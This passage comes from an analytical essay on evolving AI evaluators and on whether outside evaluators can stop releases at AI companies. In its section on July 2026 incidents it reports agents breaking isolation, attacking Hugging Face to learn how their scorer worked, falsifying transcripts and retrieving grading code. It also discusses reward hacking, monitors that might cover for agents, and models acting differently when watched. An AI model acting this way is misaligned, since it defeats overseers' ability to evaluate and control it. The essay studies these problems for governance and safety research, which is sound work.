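| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | Hidden tests on 28 tasks |
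| Polyglot (shorter programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | Hidden tests on 166 tasks |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four model reviewers, 100 papers |
| Writing proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three model graders, 20 problems |

The DeepSWE scores come to 23 tasks against 21, from one search of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance. Both searches used the language model GPT-6 Astra, which scored 68.8% with a standard set of tools. Both also scored the coding agent on the benchmark's tests, and the evolving code reviewer was an additional signal.

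It isn't clear that this reviewer caused the improvement. The winning coding agent appeared after three replacements, and the early reviewers accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Edits to code shared by the agent and the reviewer made up a large part of the changes and may have helped the agent, or the improvement may have been luck.

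The paper result is larger but harder to interpret, because all four reviewers were models and one came from the same search as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rises from about 26% to 44%. The gain doesn't depend much on the extra computation either. The best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% with about as many tokens as the baseline.

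The baseline may have been weak, though. Its fixed evaluator appears to have been a reviewer prompt from the company Sakana AI. That prompt accepted only 1% of the baseline writer's papers in the final test. An evaluator that rejects nearly everything gives a search little information about which candidates are better, so a better fixed reviewer might have narrowed the gap.

For proofs, the advantage over the baseline also remains when the grader from the same search is excluded, at 4.03 against 3.60. But a hand-designed prover scored 4.08 from the two remaining graders. In a separate comparison on 548 human-graded proofs, a grader from the full method agreed with the human grade on 67.3%, against 65.7% for a grader from a search with a fixed evaluator. Those proofs cover only 20 problems, so the two graders are practically level.

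### Do labels on old work cover new work?

The anchor for paper reviewing is a set of existing papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. The most accurate reviewer, which came from the baseline search, judged 88% of held-out papers of this kind correctly. It accepted 45% of them, but between 64% and 86% of the AI writers' papers. The AI papers may have been better, but it seems more likely that the reviewer was too lenient with them, perhaps through self-preference. Its accuracy on the labelled papers could not have revealed that leniency.

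To correct the leniency, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. With such a pool, an evaluator's score becomes

score = ½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the existing papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on the existing papers, compared with 84% for the previous reviewer. A challenger can therefore replace the current reviewer despite scoring lower on the fixed labels, if it rejects enough of the pool. The guarantee also weakens, because the pool changes between epochs and the possible loss grows by the size of that change.

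More seriously, nobody checked whether the papers in the pool deserved rejection. The rule treats them all as bad, so a reviewer can do well by recognising AI-written text instead of weak research. Equal acceptance rates would show fair treatment only if the two groups of papers were equally good, but no human expert had judged the AI papers.

The labels for DeepSWE were closer to the work the system would produce. Each task had one passing and one failing patch, both written by models, and the failing patches still passed 91% of the tests on average. The reviewers could also be checked on new patches by running the tests. One reviewer raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36 but still accepted 92% of the failing patches it saw during the search. The final reviewer, which scored 0.48, was stricter. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones,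 down from 85%, but also only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. Better anchor scores eventually led to better verdicts on new patches, but not at every step, and the final reviewer would still do poorly if it alone decided which patches to accept.

### Training without an anchor

In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and then learns from those grades. Each update also changes the grader, and there are no fixed labels for checking whether it has become better or worse. Iacob and colleagues present their anchor as protection against the drift this can cause, but the two papers they cite for that drift concern self-preference and in-context reward hacking, so they are only indirect evidence. The experiments of Africa and Ting, in which models learned to inflate grades that served as their reward, are closer to self-rewarding training.

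*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied a related loop in which small code models trained on code they had written. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The outside rules accepted programs that compiled, or that were long enough and not too repetitive. Under self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs to which it assigned the highest probability or which it rated most clearly as "good".

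The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, using the best rule of each kind.

| Model | Before training | No review | Outside rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

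Every model got much worse under every rule. Self-review did best for three of the four models, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that stable training needs outside verification. On a second benchmark, self-review did best for only one model, and training with no review did best for two.

The comparison is not quite fair to outside checks, because self-review kept a quarter of the programs, while the compilation check let through 90% in the one model for which Song and colleagues give the figure. A program can also compile and still give wrong answers. The results are therefore evidence that weak outside checks fail, more than evidence that self-review works. Making fresh, verified code 5% of the training data did not stop the decline either. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without that code.

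Song and colleagues also prove when self-review stops having any effect. Suppose the model writes program c with probability p(c), and its review accepts every program it is likely to write with the same probability κ. The distribution of accepted programs is then

p(c)κ / κ = p(c)

which is what the model would have trained on anyway. The experiment could not reach this point exactly, because self-review always rejected three quarters of the programs. But it may have come close in one respect. By the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-review selected could run, compared with 33.4% in the loop with no review.

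### Where a fixed verifier leads

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a verifier that is outside the loop but imperfect. Their model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The true weights are θ*, but the verifier works from the assumption that they are close to θ_c. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier discards data that fits this assumption poorly, and the model is refitted to the rest.

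They show that, for a suitable way of generating the data, the weights θ_k after k rounds satisfy

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise

for some ρ below 1. If the amount of data per round keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges to θ_c, the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but does not change where it ends up.

The final squared error is therefore the verifier's own, ‖θ_c − θ*‖². In the long run, the loop improves the model only if this is smaller than the model's initial error. The model can improve for some time and then get worse under the same verifier, because discarding bad data reduces random error immediately, while the verifier's bias builds up in the model more slowly.

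Small experiments had similar results. One image generator started from 500 handwritten digits. When its verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved over 40 rounds and then levelled off. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or got worse.

Regression is very different from writing papers or software, and the theorem assumes that the verifier never changes. Still, it supports the argument for replacing evaluators, because a system that learns only from a fixed evaluator may come to share its mistakes. Much the same concern applies to an anchor's labels. Iacob and colleagues accept that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but also limits them to the anchor's standard.

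### Evaluators that correct themselves or refuse to score

An evaluator can also improve when people or software find faults in it, without any search for challengers. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, did this for a business-analysis agent that their team runs, using records of 1,136 users. Models answer narrow yes-or-no questions about the agent's work, and fixed rules turn the answers into scores. When an audit finds a fault, the rule or question gets a new version and the software recomputes the results. Recomputing serves the same purpose as erasing old scores in the Red Queen method.

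They report seven corrections. In the most serious case, the evaluators received only about 6% of the text of long reports, because the software cut out the middle to save money. With the full text, the average score of the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and only one report was free of contradictions. Another metric counted a user's return within seven days as a good sign. But users returned more often after a failure (79%) than after a success (60%), partly because they had to repeat the request. Once the rule excluded repeated requests, failures no longer looked better than successes.

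Both corrections relied on evidence from outside the evaluator, namely the missing text and what users did next. A third kind of correction is more doubtful. Ren and Ahn dropped questions on which two models often disagreed, including whether the agent had overclaimed. This makes the scores more consistent, but the two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, may well share mistakes, and the evaluation no longer counts overclaiming.

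An evaluator can also decline to give a score. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, point out that a system under test helps determine what evidence exists, since a part it never uses can't produce a visible failure. In their simulation, an evaluator looked for faults in 24 parts of a decision-making system at three levels of demand, making 72 combinations. It gave a score only if at least 14 of 15 batches of data contained enough activity to compare. It refused in 18 combinations, where a forced score would have made missing evidence look like good performance.

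For the other 54 combinations, whether the evaluator found a fault depended on how much activity the fault affected. In one series of tests, it found none of the faults that affected about 15% of the activity and all of those that affected about 95%. "No fault found" is therefore weak evidence that there are no small faults, even when the evaluator has enough data to give a score.

Zhu and Chang's system also raises an alarm when new data no longer resembles the data it was set up on. In tests on fault-free data, the alarm went off in none of the 15 batches from the original level of demand and in 29 of the other 30. Those 30 had really changed, so the right response was to recompute the reference rather than report a fault. The experiment did not test whether recomputing it restores accuracy. The paper reviewers in the Red Queen experiments had no such alarm. An alarm that compared new papers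 with the labelled ones could at least have shown when a reviewer was judging papers unlike those used to qualify it.

### The gate on the evaluator

When evaluators evolve, the outside check decides which evaluator will judge the papers or patches, so it no longer has to judge each one. If the check's verdict on a challenger were reversed, a different evaluator would set the standard for the whole next epoch. Accepting a bad evaluator therefore does more damage than accepting one bad paper or patch, because an evaluator judges many of them. The final reviewer in the DeepSWE run, for example, judged 1,181 patches.

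In *Goedel Machines*, the program may change its measure of success only if it can prove that the change is useful according to its current measure. This rule prevents it from switching to a measure that promises easy rewards, but can also prevent it from correcting a faulty one. Fixed labels avoid that problem because the current evaluator's judgments don't affect how it is compared with a proposed replacement.

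The labels, the comparison and the replacement rule then have to stay out of the system's reach. In the Red Queen experiments, the meta-agent could not edit the scoring software and never saw the results that decided replacements. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future self-improving systems could have an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it. But protected labels can still go stale. The DeepSWE run used the same 114 labelled patches for all 11 replacements, which carries the usual risk of reusing hidden tests.

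A developer could therefore add one more check before a challenger replaces the current evaluator. People, or tests where they exist, would label a random sample of the system's latest work, and both evaluators would judge the same sample. A small sample would be enough to show a difference as large as the one between the DeepSWE reviewers. Among 20 failing patches, the earlier reviewers would accept about 17 and the final one about 4. Smaller differences would take far more labels, and for research papers an expert would have to provide each one.

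## Do outside evaluations decide anything at AI companies?

As far as the public record shows, outside evaluations rarely decide what an AI company does with a model. Evaluators see more of what happens inside the companies than they did a year ago, and they publish some of what they find. But the published terms of their work at OpenAI and Anthropic don't give them the power to stop a model. Nearly all the known delays came from the companies themselves or, at OpenAI, from a board committee.

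At this scale the candidate is a new model. Before the public can use it, the company decides whether to continue training it, whether staff may use it, whether it may help build the next model, and whether to release it. The company usually chooses the tests and thresholds too. An evaluation is external here only if neither the model nor the company that wants to release the model controls it.

### Models that help to evaluate models

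Companies increasingly use their models to build and supervise later ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing the research. People still run the company, but the way it develops models has moved closer to the self-improvement loops in the experiments.

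*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that companies use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A separate monitor should avoid much of the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it may still miss the same problems as the agent.

They propose that outside evaluators test a developer's claims about its monitors, including that the monitors cover every place where agents run, would detect an agent operating without permission, and can be trusted. The last claim is probably the hardest to test, because a monitor that shared an agent's goals could avoid reporting the behaviour it was meant to catch.

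Training can also make a model's scores less informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what users had asked for. Such a model may score well even if it hasn't done what people wanted.

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

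In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked part of the system that was evaluating them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main incident. To test how well agents could exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, built on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

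Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a general way to pass without doing the work. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got those answers. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily an attempt to steal the answers.

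The belief was wrong. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that second check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had, and the benchmark would have recorded successes on impossible tasks. Wahi plants impossible cases on purpose to expose this kind of cheating, but these arose by mistake and motivated much more than cheating.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsification was small in scale.

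OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's account in general terms. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In a later incident on July 19, five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

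OpenAI ran these evaluations, and the agents were not supposed to have any control over them. But a check is external only if the system can't access it in practice, which depends on the computers and networks involved. The agents looked for the metric and tampered with the record of the test, and a few changed how tests ran. An agent that can do this has some control over its own evaluation, regardless of the company's rules.

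Keeping the scoring method secret doesn't solve this on its own. In the Atari experiments, secrecy seemed to help because the agents had no way to find out more. In July, uncertainty about the scorer gave the agents a reason to look for it. A company that relies on a hidden test therefore needs strong containment. It also needs logs that the agent can't alter, because a monitor that reads falsified transcripts may approve behaviour that never happened.

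METR's investigation was itself an outside check, and OpenAI controlled much of it. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's plans for fixes. The investigators spent six days on site. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

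METR is unusually open about the pressure on it. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI responded well to at least one complaint, inviting them back with a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data.

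Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluations of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being evaluated. These are good reasons to check a model before training continues and before staff use it, as well as before release.

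### Who can stop a model, and when?

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company now has a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when staff use a model, and adds protections against large-scale misuse when the public does. If something goes wrong during training, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

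These reviews can block a model, but the company carries them out itself. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

A finding can still have consequences inside this system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which requires stronger safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient.

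The rules are also changing quickly. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, which dates mostly from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, but for now OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

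Who does the assessing also matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the people who lead this research all report to its head of safety. Either arrangement could work, but assessors are easier to overrule if they answer to the people releasing the model.

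*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company recently added a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait gives the checks time to finish, but it can block a model only if somebody has the authority to extend it when a test goes badly.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also leaves the decision inside the company. A model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a company governance body accepts the safety case.

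In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes giving the government the power to block risky training. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He opposes a general pause, but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted.

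Existing law mostly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and some that OpenAI uses only internally, if the risk is that they might evade human oversight.

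| Arrangement | Who can stop what, and when | On whose finding | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Company leadership can hold a model back before staff use or release | Mainly the company's own | Yes, if the leadership agrees |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee can halt a release | The company's, and possibly outside evaluators' | Yes |
| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | They report what they find, during and after their pilots | Their own | No |
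| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | METR reviewed models that already existed | Anthropic's and METR's | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic holds a new model back before it helps improve others | Anthropic's | For 14 days, or longer if Anthropic chooses |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A company body can hold a model back before general release | The company's | Yes, if that body agrees |
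| Amodei's proposed law | The government could block risky training | The company's and outside testers' | Yes, if it becomes law |
| California and New York laws | The state can penalise a developer that breaks the disclosure rules | Largely the developer's own reports | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | The Commission's, including its own evaluations | Yes, within the EU |

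The European Commission is the only outside body in the table that already has the power to block. That power mainly covers models on the EU market, so it would not have stopped an agent in an internal evaluation in July.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Around the same time, other company leaders called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what embedding evaluators would require in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

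The letter calls for evaluators to control their own reports and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, protection against retaliation, the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and direct communication with the company's board. None of these conditions gives evaluators the power to stop a release, so a company could meet all of them and still ignore the findings.

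OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations. Their tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
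- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, spends six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, mainly supplies findings to OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no money for the work.

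OpenAI therefore controls much of the evidence that Transluce will see and everything that happens after the verdict. But the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee can require changes to a model, including halting its release. However, the published terms do not require the committee to act on Transluce's findings.

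Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

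By December, the argument had become more specific. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute only because Apollo had the right to discuss its limits in public.

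More access would not solve every problem, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could read every transcript of a training run and still learn little if the tests that produced them never gave the model a chance to misbehave.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to address this by having evaluators verify or falsify specific claims. The OpenAI pilot has four: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Specific claims work well as release conditions because a company could agree in advance not to release a model if an evaluator falsifies one of them, but OpenAI has made no such commitment. Some claims are much easier to falsify than to verify, since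 a model that has never attempted subversion looks the same as one whose attempts nobody noticed.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in being influential, but the concern seems right. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, the loop recorded an accurate count but did not act on it, so the count did nothing to keep bad edits off the pages.

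### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to showing what happens when an outside evaluator disagrees with a company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing serious risks, has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires overall capabilities to be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause.

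In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that Anthropic was less certain in the private one, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it called exceeding 2 overall "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

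METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement is small, and better measurement may not resolve it. METR's estimate of the acceleration in its later assessment ranged from about 1.3 to 3, with the threshold of 2 well inside the range, so the result depends on how the policy treats uncertainty. A rule that acted on a plausible crossing would have applied in July, while a rule that waited for clear evidence might not apply until the real figure was far above 2. If the company also interprets the evidence, it can honestly conclude for quite a long time that it is below its own threshold.

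Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In documents for its planned stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's wording, or Anthropic may have reached the same view from its own newer data.

METR's verdict on the models of July 15 also came late. METR published it on November 5, nearly four months afterwards, so even a finding of high risk could not have prevented the models' use in the meantime. The public can't fully check the verdict either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That risk is real, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

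Whether METR's review could have stopped a release depends on what Anthropic would have done if METR had found the risk to be high. Anthropic might well have held its models back, under pressure from staff, investors and the government. Nobody can tell, because no embedded evaluator has yet published such a finding about a model a company was about to release.

### Has an outside finding ever changed a release?

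The clearest known delays at OpenAI came from its Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions. The committee can evidently affect timing, but it is part of OpenAI's board, and its requests may have rested entirely on the company's own tests.

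Other pauses followed internal findings. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited access to a model trained for very long tasks when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

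Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, but there is no evidence that METR's findings caused the delay.

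In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, and released a later version that it considered much improved. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

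The public record may understate how much outside evaluators achieve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments include time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This delay is sensible because publishing an unfixed security hole helps attackers, but it also means the public may learn of a useful finding only after the company has fixed the fault. NPR notes that outside researchers have identified loopholes that companies had missed. Outside findings therefore probably change models, but it is very hard to find a clear case in which one stopped or delayed a release.

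### The case against a mandatory gate

Companies worry that a binding check would slow them down while their competitors carried on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI makes this argument but concludes that all the leading developers should accept the same rules. Competition is a strong argument against a check that binds only one company, but it is much weaker when the check applies to everyone. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show at each agreed level of capability that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal doesn't yet set the threshold or explain how a developer would pass.

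A better objection is that the tests aren't ready. Each time a bad check wrongly blocked a release, it could keep a useful model from a very large number of people. It would also take years to measure the error rate of a release gate. Even a company that built ten dangerous models a year would need almost six years to supply the roughly 59 bad candidates that Wang and Qi call for.

Evaluators can test individual checks in the release process long before anyone can measure the reliability of the release decision as a whole. They can have agents misbehave deliberately and count how often the monitors detect it. OpenAI has already worked with METR to stress-test its monitors and plans another assessment. Such tests would show which checks are reliable enough to block a model.

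People on opposite sides of the argument worry about capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that a leading company could help write rules that hold its rivals back. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a different complaint, about Amodei's earlier September essay. It supports regulation but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

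Evaluators can also be captured by the companies they evaluate. Companies choose which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that loses access can do little. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, but never an amount that depends on the result. Financial auditors are paid in the same way, and the arrangement has well-known weaknesses. An evaluator with a veto would face more pressure than one that only writes reports, and it would have to answer to someone for mistaken vetoes.

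Compulsory assessments aren't necessarily useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A company that passes a weak compulsory audit can also cite the result when asked harder questions.

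These objections are stronger against giving an evaluator the final say than against making a company wait until a finding is answered. OpenAI already has most of what the second arrangement needs, because Transluce's full report goes to a committee that can halt a release. The company could add a rule that a model stays at its current stage of release until the committee has read any serious outside finding about it and replied in writing. A mistaken finding would then delay the model by days or weeks, the committee would remain accountable for the decision, and the evaluator could say publicly that it had objected. The rule would have to cover models that only staff can use, since the agents were at that stage in July.
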